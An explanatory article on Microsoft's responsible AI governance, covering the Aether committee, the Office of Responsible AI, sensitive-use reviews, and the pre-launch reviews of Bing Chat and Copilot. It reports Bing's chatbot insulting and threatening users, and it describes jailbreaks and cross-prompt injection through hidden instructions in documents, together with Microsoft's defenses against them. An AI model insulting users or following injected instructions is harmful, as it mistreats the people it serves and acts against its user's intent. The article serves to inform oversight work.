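# Microsoft's Aether Committee, Office of Responsible AI and sensitive-use reviews

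## The bodies that review AI at Microsoft

Microsoft develops AI models, offers its own and other companies' models to customers through its cloud, and builds AI into products such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistants. It reviews this work internally under a program it calls responsible AI. An advisory committee named Aether studies new questions and advises senior leaders. The Office of Responsible AI (ORA) writes the company's AI rules and reviews high-risk cases. The Responsible AI Council, a group of executives, oversees the program each quarter, and employees in the product and sales groups apply the rules daily. Most public information about these bodies comes from Microsoft, especially the transparency report it has issued every year since 2024.

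### Aether

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges on Twitter, and within days users had it posting hateful messages. Microsoft had few internal processes to govern such work at the time, according to IT Pro's 2020 article *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* About three months after the company withdrew the bot, chief executive Satya Nadella argued in a Slate essay that people and AI could get along if developers worked under strict safeguards.

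Eric Horvitz, a technical fellow and director at Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether that same year, according to the *Aether Committee* page of Horvitz's website. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* dates the founding to 2017, probably because Horvitz counts that as the committee's first year. The name is short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and Microsoft often uses a longer version that adds "effects".

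Aether considers questions on which Microsoft has no settled view and makes recommendations. Its members have come from research, engineering, sales, law and policy, and expert groups, each focused on one topic, do much of its work. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a 2020 Microsoft factsheet, lists six of these groups: sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, the explanation of AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. Some of these groups also built software tools. Two that came out of Aether are FairLearn, a toolkit for finding and reducing bias in models, and InterpretML, which helps developers see why a model made a given prediction.

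Accounts differ on whether the early committee could stop a product. IT Pro described it as purely advisory, with no power to make or enforce policy. But in 2017 its working group on sensitive uses proposed criteria for sending risky applications to a special review before deployment, and Horvitz writes that these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customer engagements and limit others. The two accounts are compatible, given how hard cases were handled. The working group took them to the full committee, and Aether carried those that raised new or unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the tradeoffs of each. The leaders could then say no. Aether's influence therefore depended on whether executives listened, and Horvitz does not say how often they overruled it.

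Aether also has two kinds of longer project alongside its working groups. In one, called a Laser study, experts from several teams spend weeks or months examining a single emerging, potentially disruptive technology. They assess what it can do and how it might cause harm, then recommend immediate mitigations and longer-term research. Senior leaders receive the results. Aether ran Laser studies on early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and of OpenAI's GPT-4, months before either became generally available. A study can influence a launch, but the product team and its executives decide what to do with the advice.

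The other kind, which Aether calls a strategic focus project, addresses a single problem. One that began in 2019 was a search for technical ways to certify where a photograph or video came from. It led to Project Origin, a collaboration with the BBC, CBC and the New York Times, and later to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard lets publishers attach a verifiable history to a file. This work concerns the wider media more than the review of Microsoft's own products.

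### The Office of Responsible AI

According to IT Pro, the limits of Aether's purely advisory role soon became clear, and Microsoft created a separate Office of Responsible AI (ORA) to write and enforce policy. IT Pro dates the office to 2018, but Horvitz gives 2019, which fits better with Natasha Crampton having led it since July 2019. Aether helped set up ORA and handed over several functions to it, including the review of sensitive uses. ORA also wrote the company's AI rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, with help from Aether's experts.

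Microsoft's 2020 factsheet gives ORA four tasks:

- **Internal policy:** ORA sets company-wide rules and decides which teams are responsible for what.
- **Enablement:** it prepares employees, customers and partners to put the rules into practice.
- **Case management:** it reviews sensitive uses, meaning those that could seriously affect a person's safety, rights or life opportunities.
- **Public policy:** it works on the laws, norms and standards that governments and others are drawing up for AI.

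So one office writes the rules, teaches them, applies them to cases and argues Microsoft's position on what the law should require. Within it, Mike Jackson heads governance, enablement and legal matters, while Amanda Craig Deckard leads the public policy team, according to Microsoft's *Amanda Craig Deckard* profile.

Crampton was lead counsel to Aether before she joined the office. Before that, she spent seven years in Microsoft's Australian and New Zealand business. ChIPs Network's *Natasha Crampton* speaker page describes her as the company's first chief responsible AI officer, a role she has held since 2019. By February 2026 she was also a vice president, as her byline on Microsoft's *On the Issues* blog shows. She has also served in a personal capacity on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton* page.

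The Office of Responsible AI chooses topics for new rules based on changes in the law, product plans, earlier reviews and incident reports. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the office then drafts the policy in consultation with researchers, engineers and lawyers. Meanwhile, a separate engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions that product groups will need to comply. Engineering teams see the policy and these materials before the rule takes effect.

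Of these bodies, ORA has the clearest power over products. It can place a use on a restricted list, and a deployment in a restricted category cannot go ahead. It also takes part in the checks that a project must pass before release if it is sensitive or includes generative AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated article about the company's own IT department, describes these checks. The senior leadership team may have the final say, however, as IT Pro reported in 2020 that recommendations on sensitive cases went to that team.

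### From the Board to the product team

ORA is part of a chain of executives and staff. The table draws on Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and the company's two earlier descriptions, which give more detail on the lower levels.

| Body | What it receives | What it produces | Hold over a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of the Board | Regular reports on progress | Guidance for the program | Microsoft describes no part in single launches |
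| Responsible AI Council | Quarterly reports on the company's commitments | Strategic direction and executive backing | Authority through its members; Microsoft describes oversight of the program, not rulings on products |
| Responsible AI corporate vice presidents | Updates from their division lead | Oversight of their own group's compliance | Accountable for whether the group follows policy |
| Division leads | New policies and procedures | Day-to-day operation of the rules in the division | Run the process that products go through |
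| Responsible AI Champs | Project registrations and questions from developers | Advice and reviews of impact assessments | Review a project before its release |

Brad Smith, now vice chair as well as president, leads the Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. The corporate vice presidents who sit on it represent engineering, sales and the business functions, and most report directly to someone at executive vice president level. The Council's members can therefore make a division comply. The drawback is that Scott helps lead the oversight of a technology he is also responsible for advancing, and the vice presidents are senior figures in the divisions whose conduct they oversee.

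ORA's place in the chain is less clear than the table might suggest. In the article on its IT department, Microsoft writes that the office "reports into" the Board. The transparency reports describe a looser relationship, in which responsible AI leaders keep a Board committee informed and ask it for guidance, and the 2025 report lists the Board, executive leadership and ORA in that order. By that account, ORA sits under the executives. This matters if ORA and an executive ever disagree about a launch, because directors who hear about progress at intervals are poorly placed to settle the dispute.

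Microsoft started the Champs program, the lowest level of review, in 2020 and later added the more senior roles above it. In the IT department, which has more than 80 AI projects under way, an engineering team registers each new system in an internal tool during the design phase and names the Champ who should review it. The team's answers on the registration form determine which further requirements apply. Before launch, the team files a fuller assessment of the data the system will use, the harm it could do and the steps taken to prevent that harm. Because Champs are colleagues of the people they review, they know the product well and can step in early, which an office at headquarters would struggle to do across a company of this size, but they are also less detached from the product. Employees who think the process has failed can use the whistleblower policy, which Microsoft updated in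 the year to mid-2026 to cover concerns about AI.

### The principles and the Responsible AI Standard

All of these people work from six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft drafted a first set in 2016 and formally adopted the six in 2018. The Responsible AI Standard turns each principle into requirements that a team must meet, because an engineer cannot test a product against a word like "fairness".

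Microsoft dates the first version of the Standard, a trial, to 2019. In spring 2020 Crampton told IT Pro that the pilot had been running for almost five months and that she expected the whole company to have the Standard during 2021. Microsoft revised the Standard in 2022 and published it for the first time. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI. In 2024 it introduced further policies on how teams develop and deploy models, partly to prepare for the European Union's AI Act. ORA added restricted uses to match the practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, and sent engineering teams a questionnaire to find existing products that might fall under a ban. In February 2025 Microsoft published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

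By then the rules had accumulated in layers, and in the year to mid-2026 Microsoft rebuilt the Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company checked the new structure against more than 100 existing and proposed laws. The Standard now has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and sorts it into models, platform services (tools customers use to build their own AI) and applications. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies for its employees or the public.

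Within the Developer Chapter, core requirements apply at each of the three layers. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying capabilities or uses that need extra assessment. Additional scenario requirements apply in particular cases, such as frontier models, AI agents that carry out multistep tasks, or sensitive interactions. An application containing an agent would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. The sensitive-interactions scenario is based on a new policy for chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires teams to use techniques that prevent the chatbot from behaving like a human and to set limits that keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger safeguards for young people.

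The Deployer Chapter covers products that Microsoft did not make and therefore knows less about. A team first reads the original developer's documentation and determines whether the planned use is sensitive or restricted. It then assesses the risks of its own deployment, including foreseeable misuse, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. After launch, it must monitor the application and keep a plan for incidents. Microsoft's own products stay under the Developer Chapter even when its employees are the users.

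Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a post that accompanied the transparency report, presents the division into core and scenario requirements as a way to keep up with the technology. The company can revise the rules for agents without reopening everything else. This flexibility also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a past decision, because the requirements that applied to a product at launch may have changed a few months later.

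### Aether's standing in 2026

Aether has returned to an advisory role now that ORA manages the reviews and the rules. Horvitz says it now advises senior leaders, ORA and the engineering teams on frontier topics. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft still counted the committee as part of the wider responsible AI community, along with Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their flaws. In a footnote, Microsoft credited Aether and its working groups with expertise on the state of the art. The body of the 2026 report does not name the committee, even in its account of people and processes.

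As of September 2026, Microsoft states in Horvitz's official profile that he "founded and chairs" the committee. He joined Microsoft in 1993 and became its first chief scientific officer in 2020, when People Matters' *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* called him Aether's co-chair. As of October 2024, Dean Carignan was chief of staff for both Aether and the Office of the Chief Scientist, according to Microsoft's *Dean Carignan* profile. The same profile suggests that the Office of the Chief Scientist is part of the chief technology officer's organization, which would give the committee a short path to Kevin Scott, and through him to the Council.

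Aether's absence from the 2026 report is therefore weak evidence that the committee has closed, and stronger evidence that it no longer has a formal place in the process Microsoft presents to the public. Part of its remaining work also overlaps with the Emerging Technologies program, which ORA launched in 2025 to examine new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate a computer, before formal policy covers them, and to give product teams early guidance. Microsoft has not explained how the program and Aether divide the work.

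## How a sensitive-use review works

Sensitive-use review, which ORA took over from Aether in 2019, is how Microsoft can stop or change an individual project. It covers every kind of AI, from chatbots to camera software, including both the company's own products and systems its staff build for one customer. A review starts when an employee reports a project and ends with requirements that the project team must meet or, in some cases, a refusal.

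### The three criteria

Employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives an example of each:

- have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritizes access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alert system in a factory might;
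- restrict or undermine a person's human rights, as computer vision in a public space might if it limited people's freedom to assemble.

Because the test includes misuse, a team cannot skip the review by showing that its own purpose is harmless.

Aether's working group on sensitive uses proposed the criteria in 2017, and Eric Horvitz's website calls the definition "remarkably stable". In the detailed version on that site, legal status includes a person's standing as a minor, a guardian or a citizen, and life opportunities include credit, education, jobs, housing and insurance. The rights include privacy, freedom of movement and peaceful assembly.

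The subjects have stayed the same, but the wording of the threshold varies. Horvitz's version applies where harm has a "significant probability" and where the effect on someone's legal position or opportunities is negative. The current text requires only that a system could have a consequential impact, good or bad. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page that offers the process as a model for other organizations, lists the denial of services such as housing or healthcare instead of the broader category of legal status and life opportunities. Read literally, the current text requires teams to report more projects, including some they expect to help people.

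Microsoft now also uses the program to spot projects that new laws may class as high-risk, in areas such as law enforcement, mental health and biometric identification.

### Sensitive, restricted and limited-access uses

A sensitive use needs a review but may well go ahead, while a restricted use is already forbidden or limited by an ORA rule. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to a voluntary international reporting scheme, adds that ORA updates these restrictions periodically. It also describes "unsupported" uses, a label closer to a warning than a ban. These are uses for which a team did not design or evaluate its system, or which Microsoft recommends that customers avoid.

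Restrictions apply to sales staff and customers as well as engineers. When ORA added restricted uses to match the bans in the EU's AI Act, Microsoft also told its sellers not to market general-purpose AI for the banned practices, according to its 2025 transparency report. It expressly banned social scoring in its code of conduct for business customers. The company's internal workflow tool still includes screening questions about the banned practices, which teams working on new systems have to answer.

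Under its limited access policy, Microsoft sells face recognition and synthetic voices only to customers it has approved. Customers also need approval to fully reconfigure the safety filters on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. Applicants must disclose what they want the service for, and that use must be one Microsoft has defined as acceptable. Microsoft may later ask them to verify that their answers still hold. Government agencies must meet strict criteria before they can use face recognition, and no customer may use the voice service to impersonate a politician in a misleading way. The policy came out of sensitive-use reviews, according to Microsoft's May 2023 white paper, *Governing AI*.

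### From report to requirements

The employee who reports a case may be an engineer on a product or a seller whose customer has asked for something risky. According to the training page, the employee uses a central submission tool, which routes the case to the local Responsible AI Champ. Cases can also come up through the impact assessment that a team writes about its system. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of such forms, describes Microsoft's template, which includes questions about restricted, unsupported and sensitive uses, and about deliberate and accidental misuse. The team behind Copilot for Security, a tool for security analysts, found through its impact assessment that the product might qualify as a sensitive use and submitted it early in development.

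ORA's Sensitive Uses team then confirms that the case meets the criteria and gathers the facts with the project team and its Champ. The reviewers read the impact assessment and product documentation, stay in close contact with the people building the system, and consult specialists elsewhere in Microsoft. They try to determine who would suffer if the system failed or someone misused it, and whether the technology is ready for this particular job. Good laboratory results may not show that it is ready, so Microsoft also came to value testing under working conditions.

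The reviewers next look for an earlier case that provides guidance for a similar scenario. If they find one, they can apply it. Otherwise they deliberate, as Microsoft (2021) explained in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*. Using precedent saves time and keeps rulings consistent. It also means that one early ruling can settle later cases that never receive a full discussion.

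Cases that are new or have an especially high impact go to the Sensitive Uses Panel. Its members come from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing groups around the world. The Panel reviews the project and gives advice, and the Sensitive Uses team issues the requirements.

The training page still describes the older route, in which hard cases go from the Champ to Aether's working group and, if necessary, to the senior leadership team for a decision. Horvitz's website places the program under ORA, and the 2023 white paper and 2025 transparency report describe the Panel. Neither of these two documents mentions a decision by senior leaders or rules one out, so the executives' present role is less clear.

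Reviewers write these requirements for each project, in addition to those in the Responsible AI Standard. In its first transparency report, from 2024, Microsoft gives the example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about workplace benefits. If an employee asks about a colleague's performance, the chatbot might invent a plausible answer because it has no data on the subject. Possible remedies include instructions that limit which questions it answers and a barrier between it and private data.

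A review can also determine whether a project goes ahead. A Microsoft witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when a project meets one of the criteria, the governance team reviews "whether we can move forward", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### The police request for face recognition

The training page describes one case. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a face recognition system to supplement its existing identity checks. The agency wanted to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three scenarios. The Champ assessed them with ORA, the account teams and the customer, and they decided to send all three to Aether's working group, which ruled on each separately.

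The group declined to support the traffic stops. It called the use premature because neither the technology nor the system around it was mature enough to limit the harm from a mistake. Officers would be scanning faces in uncontrolled conditions, and a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. The training page also cites research showing that AI misidentifies women and minorities more often, so these groups would probably bear more of the errors.

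Inside the prison, the group was willing to support a proof of concept, meaning a trial version of the system, on four conditions:

- People had to keep appropriate control over the system.
- Microsoft and the customer had to set up a way to exchange feedback.
- The customer had to train the staff who would work with it.
- The customer had to return to Microsoft about any deployment beyond the scenarios it had agreed to support.

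Recognition is easier in a prison because the setting is more controlled. But prisoners cannot easily refuse a scan, and Microsoft does not explain how the group weighed that.

Brad Smith described what is probably the same case at a Stanford conference in April 2019. *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019), a Reuters story in The Star, reports that a California agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Claims Journal (2019), which ran the same story, quotes Smith as saying that officers wanted to run a scan "anytime they pulled anyone over" and compare the face with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that the system would lead police to hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately, because its training pictures were mostly of white men. Weiss (2019) reported that the company did sell the technology to an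 American prison, which also fits the training page.

The accounts differ on the outcome, however. Smith said that Microsoft rejected the request, while on the training page the customer dropped the traffic stops after Microsoft explained the problems. The dates also don't fit together. Microsoft wrote in a 2021 post that it drew a red line against this use as early as 2018, before it set up ORA or the Champs program, yet both take part in the training page's version. Either Microsoft retold an old case using its newer job titles, or it received two very similar requests.

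Microsoft later adopted a broader rule. In June 2020 Smith said that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology*. The earlier review had helped persuade Microsoft that such laws were necessary. But IBM had announced its withdrawal earlier that week and Amazon a one-year halt the day before, so the review alone does not explain the timing.

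### Synthetic voices, face analysis and radiology reports

Most of the cases Microsoft describes end with limits on a product. One case involved Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real speaker's. AT&T used it to let visitors to a store talk with Bugs Bunny, and people at risk of losing their voice can use it to preserve a copy. Someone could also use it to impersonate a speaker and deceive listeners.

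Custom Neural Voice went through several sensitive-use reviews as Microsoft made it more widely available, and these reviews led to overlapping controls. Microsoft restricted access, defined acceptable uses in an application form, and required the speaker's consent. It also added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice.

In June 2022 Microsoft extended similar controls to face recognition. According to its Azure blog, new customers had to apply for access starting immediately, while existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to get approval. Simple face detection, which finds a face in an image without identifying the person, remained open to everyone.

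Microsoft also withdrew features that were supposed to infer a person's emotions, gender, age and details such as hair and makeup from their face. It said it ended emotion detection mainly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is, the link between expression and feeling does not hold across regions and groups of people, and the technology raises privacy concerns. Customers could also use such features to stereotype people or deny them services. Microsoft kept the features for some accessibility tools, including its Seeing AI app.

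The review's role in these decisions varied. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) credits the review directly with the controls on synthetic voices and says the company built on those lessons for face recognition. The post attributes the end of emotion detection mainly to bringing the face service into line with the Responsible AI Standard, which requires a system to be fit for its purpose.

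A more recent case is Smart Impression, a feature that helps radiologists write reports. The "impression" is the part of a radiology report that summarizes the important findings and recommendations for the patient's care. Smart Impression uses a language model to draft it from the radiologist's own findings. The main risk in the review was that the draft might not match those findings. For each release, the product team ran automated tests for such errors and had practicing radiologists look for problems such as an added finding or a missing location in the body.

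Under the requirements that followed, the feature is off by default, and a draft cannot enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed it and signed off. Microsoft first tried the feature privately with more than 100 radiologists, on 40,000 reports. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits.

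Those figures suggest the tool is useful, but they measure acceptance, and a busy radiologist can accept a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft names overreliance as a common concern in its reviews of health products. The case study does not report how often accepted drafts contained mistakes.

### How many cases, and with what result

Microsoft has published running totals since 2021.

| Period | Total cases | Further detail | Source |
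|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | Over 200 | More cases from March 2020, as teams and customers turned to AI during the pandemic | Microsoft, 2021 |
| July 2019 to May 2023 | Over 600 | Almost 150 of them from July 2022 | Microsoft, 2023 |
| 2019 to the 2024 report | Over 900 | 300 in 2023, nearly 70% of them involving generative AI | Microsoft, 2024 |
| 2019 to June 2026 | Over 1,900 | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Microsoft, 2026 |

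The latest yearly figure is about three times the rate of the program's first eighteen months, but the totals are not strictly comparable. The two earlier documents count reviews, while the two later ones count submissions, which may include projects that turned out not to meet the criteria. The count can also rise because employees have become better at reporting or because Microsoft is building more AI.

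The mix of cases has changed with the technology. Generative AI accounted for 77% of cases in 2024. From July 2025 to June 2026, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents, including agents that operate a computer, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Of those systems, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services.

Scientific research is another growing source of sensitive-use reviews. Microsoft's MatterGen, for example, helps researchers discover new materials, which could have many later uses. For projects like this, reviewers usually work with the team to describe in detail how someone could misuse the results, and then design safeguards against that misuse.

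None of these totals comes with a count of the projects Microsoft refused or delayed, or of the times executives overruled the reviewers. Microsoft says only that it has declined some projects. Smith said in 2019 that the company had turned down a deal, besides the California request, to put face recognition on cameras across a foreign capital, but reports of his remarks do not say whether that decision went through a sensitive-use review. Without a count of outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the 450 reviews in a year were serious examinations or mostly quick approvals.

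Some shareholders have wanted an outside check. According to Fortune (2021), Microsoft agreed that year to commission a human rights review from the law firm Foley Hoag after investors led by a Catholic religious order filed a proposal about the company's government contracts.

The process also depends on someone recognizing a sensitive use and reporting it. Sellers have a reason not to look hard for problems that could delay a deal. Microsoft tries to reduce this risk through the impact assessment, an anonymous channel for concerns, and training, which reached more than 145,000 employees in 2020. *Governing AI* lists auditing as one layer of the wider governance framework, but its account of sensitive-use review begins with a report and does not explain how ORA would find a project that nobody had reported.

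The review can also miss systems that customers build on their own. It applies when Microsoft's personnel help develop or deploy a system, so a customer that buys ordinary cloud services and builds a surveillance tool without help might never trigger a review. Microsoft would then have to rely on its contract terms and, for some services, on limited access. The impact assessment has a similar gap because Microsoft wrote it for product teams, whereas the US and Canadian government forms in the classroom study are for the public agencies that plan to use a system. It is uncertain whether a sensitive-use review played any part in Microsoft's 2025 decision to cut off services to an Israeli military unit.

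## How Bing Chat and Copilot were reviewed before launch

Microsoft also reviews generative AI products centrally before they launch, whether or not anyone has reported them as sensitive. This review took its present form after Bing Chat, a search chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and had to restrict the same month. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI that several groups had examined before the launch.

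### Checks in place before Bing Chat

Aether's experts examined a pre-release version of GPT-4 in a Laser study. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the study gave product teams guidance months before GPT-4 became generally available. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, a month after Bing Chat launched, so the website's account does not show how much of the guidance arrived in time for Bing.

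The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI set up together, had a more formal role. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached them needed a review before its first release or later deployment in a product. Staff gave the board documents describing the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Where appropriate, the documents also covered attacks by testers and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product, since a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

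Microsoft described this arrangement in a submission to the UK government's AI Safety Summit, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to October 26, 2023. It wrote that the board's processes went back to 2021 and that it had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Its description of the board omits the thresholds, the members and the date of the GPT-4 review. The date matters because people outside Microsoft may have been using GPT-4 through Bing as early as 2022.

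### From the India test to the five-turn limit

Microsoft began analyzing GPT-4 in late summer 2022. Working with OpenAI, its testers ran the model without added safeguards and tried to make it produce harmful answers, to learn its limits and how people might misuse it.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that by November, members of the public in India were using a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, and that it already had problems similar to those that later made news. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told one user there, named Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed", and that when Gupta raised the possibility of sharing screenshots, it said this would be "futile and desperate". Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first disclose the India test or anything it had learned from it.

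In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about building a search chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Microsoft went ahead with the launch, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* concludes that it seems to have ignored the warning. Microsoft might instead have taken the warning seriously and decided that a limited preview would contain the problem.

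Bing Chat opened in February 2023 to a small but growing group of users. In long conversations it insulted and threatened people. One exchange left Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, "deeply unsettled". Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply.

### What Microsoft had tested

In *Governing AI*, its May 2023 white paper, Microsoft presents Bing as an example of its full review program. The Office of Responsible AI, Aether, Microsoft Research and the engineering teams all took part. After the work on the model alone, experts from several disciplines tried to break the Bing application in many rounds of testing before the preview. Other testers used it normally, which should have given the company some idea of how it would respond to ordinary users.

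Microsoft recognized that these exercises could find examples of a problem but not show how common it was. It therefore built partly automated tests for three kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, in which a user's prompt gets around the safeguards;
- harmful content;
- ungrounded content, meaning statements that the sources do not support.

The team ran the tests on each change before putting it into production, and added to them as it discovered new problems.

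The launch version also used classifiers, programs that label text, to check both users' prompts and Bing's answers. If they flagged something, Bing could withhold its reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. Standing instructions guided the model's behavior and directed it to base its answers on text from the top search results. Bing linked to those sources so users could check the answers, and it displayed notices that they were dealing with an AI system.

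Microsoft added the turn limit later. The company writes that it learned during the preview that very long sessions could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with Bing's intended tone. This is a mild description of insults and threats, but it identifies a real technical problem. Each turn adds to the text the model works from, so a test of short exchanges could miss behavior that emerges only after many turns.

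Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the India test took place outside the lab, and Gupta received those hostile replies months before Roose's conversation. The feedback may never have reached the people who approved the launch, or they may have dismissed it as rare. The Bing case study in *Governing AI* leaves out the India test, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations.

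By October 2023 Microsoft was introducing a process for its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, to test every generative AI product rated high risk. The company also told the UK government that testers had to repeat each attack several times, since a prompt that fails once may succeed later. Both measures would make a review more thorough, but a tester would still have to hold a long conversation to find the problem Roose found.

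### Did the India test bypass the safety board?

A more serious allegation is that the chatbot in India already ran on GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, made a version of this claim to the New York Times in 2024. As Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* summarized it, "some employees believed" that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it adequately. Microsoft denied the claim, and its spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4.

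Kokotajlo's claim was secondhand, but it fits Microsoft's own dates. The company had been working with GPT-4 since late summer 2022, so it could have used the model in a November test, though the dates don't prove that it did.

The New Yorker returned to the episode in a 16,000-word investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews to examine whether Altman could be trusted. Semafor covered the article on April 6 in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), and Farrow and Marantz discussed it with Klonick a week later in a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

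According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the India test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

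Madhyamam also writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI having advised against the test. Most likely, some OpenAI staff knew of the plan but the directors did not. If so, OpenAI was partly responsible for the failure, because its directors could not object to a deployment they did not know about.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft then reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam places this after the New Yorker article but does not quote Microsoft's statement, so the reversal is better supported than its date. The reported confirmation covers only which model Microsoft used. The claim that the company lacked the board's approval still rests on the New Yorker's reporting and on former OpenAI employees.

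One of those former employees, Rosie Campbell, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers called her to describe working on safety at OpenAI. She thought the model itself posed no huge risk in the GPT-4 deployment. Her answer is more credible because Musk's side had reason to want a more alarming one.

Her view makes the India test look less dangerous, but it does not excuse skipping the review. The thresholds existed so that the two companies would examine a capable model before deploying it, even when the people in charge already thought it was safe. The test in India involved real users, at least one of whom received abuse, though Microsoft might argue that a limited test in one country was not yet a deployment. Microsoft's published description of the board doesn't say how the rules treated experiments.

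It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the process to change over time, and the chapters on release decisions in its 2025 and 2026 transparency reports do not mention the board. The companies may have closed it, or Microsoft may have left it out because it is a joint body and the reports cover Microsoft's own program. The chapters describe Microsoft's own reviews, which in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, so OpenAI's models still go through a check at Microsoft.

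### Copilot Voice and Copilot Cowork

Microsoft describes its reviews of later Copilot products in more detail. When it relaunched its consumer Copilot in October 2024, it added Copilot Voice, which lets people talk with Copilot using the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Because speech brought new risks, Copilot Voice went through a sensitive-use review. Internal and external red teams attacked the model and the finished application, with and without safeguards.

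The reviewers were concerned that the system might imitate a real person's voice, be vulnerable to spoken jailbreaks or reproduce other people's content. To measure these risks, the product team collected conversations between human evaluators and Copilot, and used language models to generate hostile ones. A language model then scored the conversations, and people checked its scores by reading the transcripts or listening to the audio. This check is important because the model could make the same mistake thousands of times without anyone noticing.

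The team responded by training the model further, giving it standing instructions, and adding classifiers for both what users say and what Copilot answers. It also added a speech safeguard that compares Copilot's voice with the voices users can choose and blocks output that differs too much from them. This is simpler than trying to recognize everyone the system might imitate. Microsoft does not report how often the system mimicked someone before or after the change.

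Copilot Cowork, from 2026, can act on a user's behalf within Microsoft 365, the company's office software, for example by sending emails with attachments or arranging meetings. This ability qualified it for a sensitive-use review, in which the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified four main risks: jailbreaks, harmful content, poor accuracy or robustness, and cross-prompt injection. In a cross-prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user.

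The product team tested Cowork against these risks and checked that it stayed on task and based its work on relevant material. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" without a loss of performance. It gives no figures or basis for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how often an attack still works.

Cowork can access only what its user can already open. It treats outside data with caution and alerts the user to suspected prompt injections. It refuses to assess the performance of individual employees or to profile people by protected characteristics, and it labels its output so recipients know AI helped produce it. It must get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. That exception makes long tasks practical, but a broadly worded request could remove the approval step for later actions.

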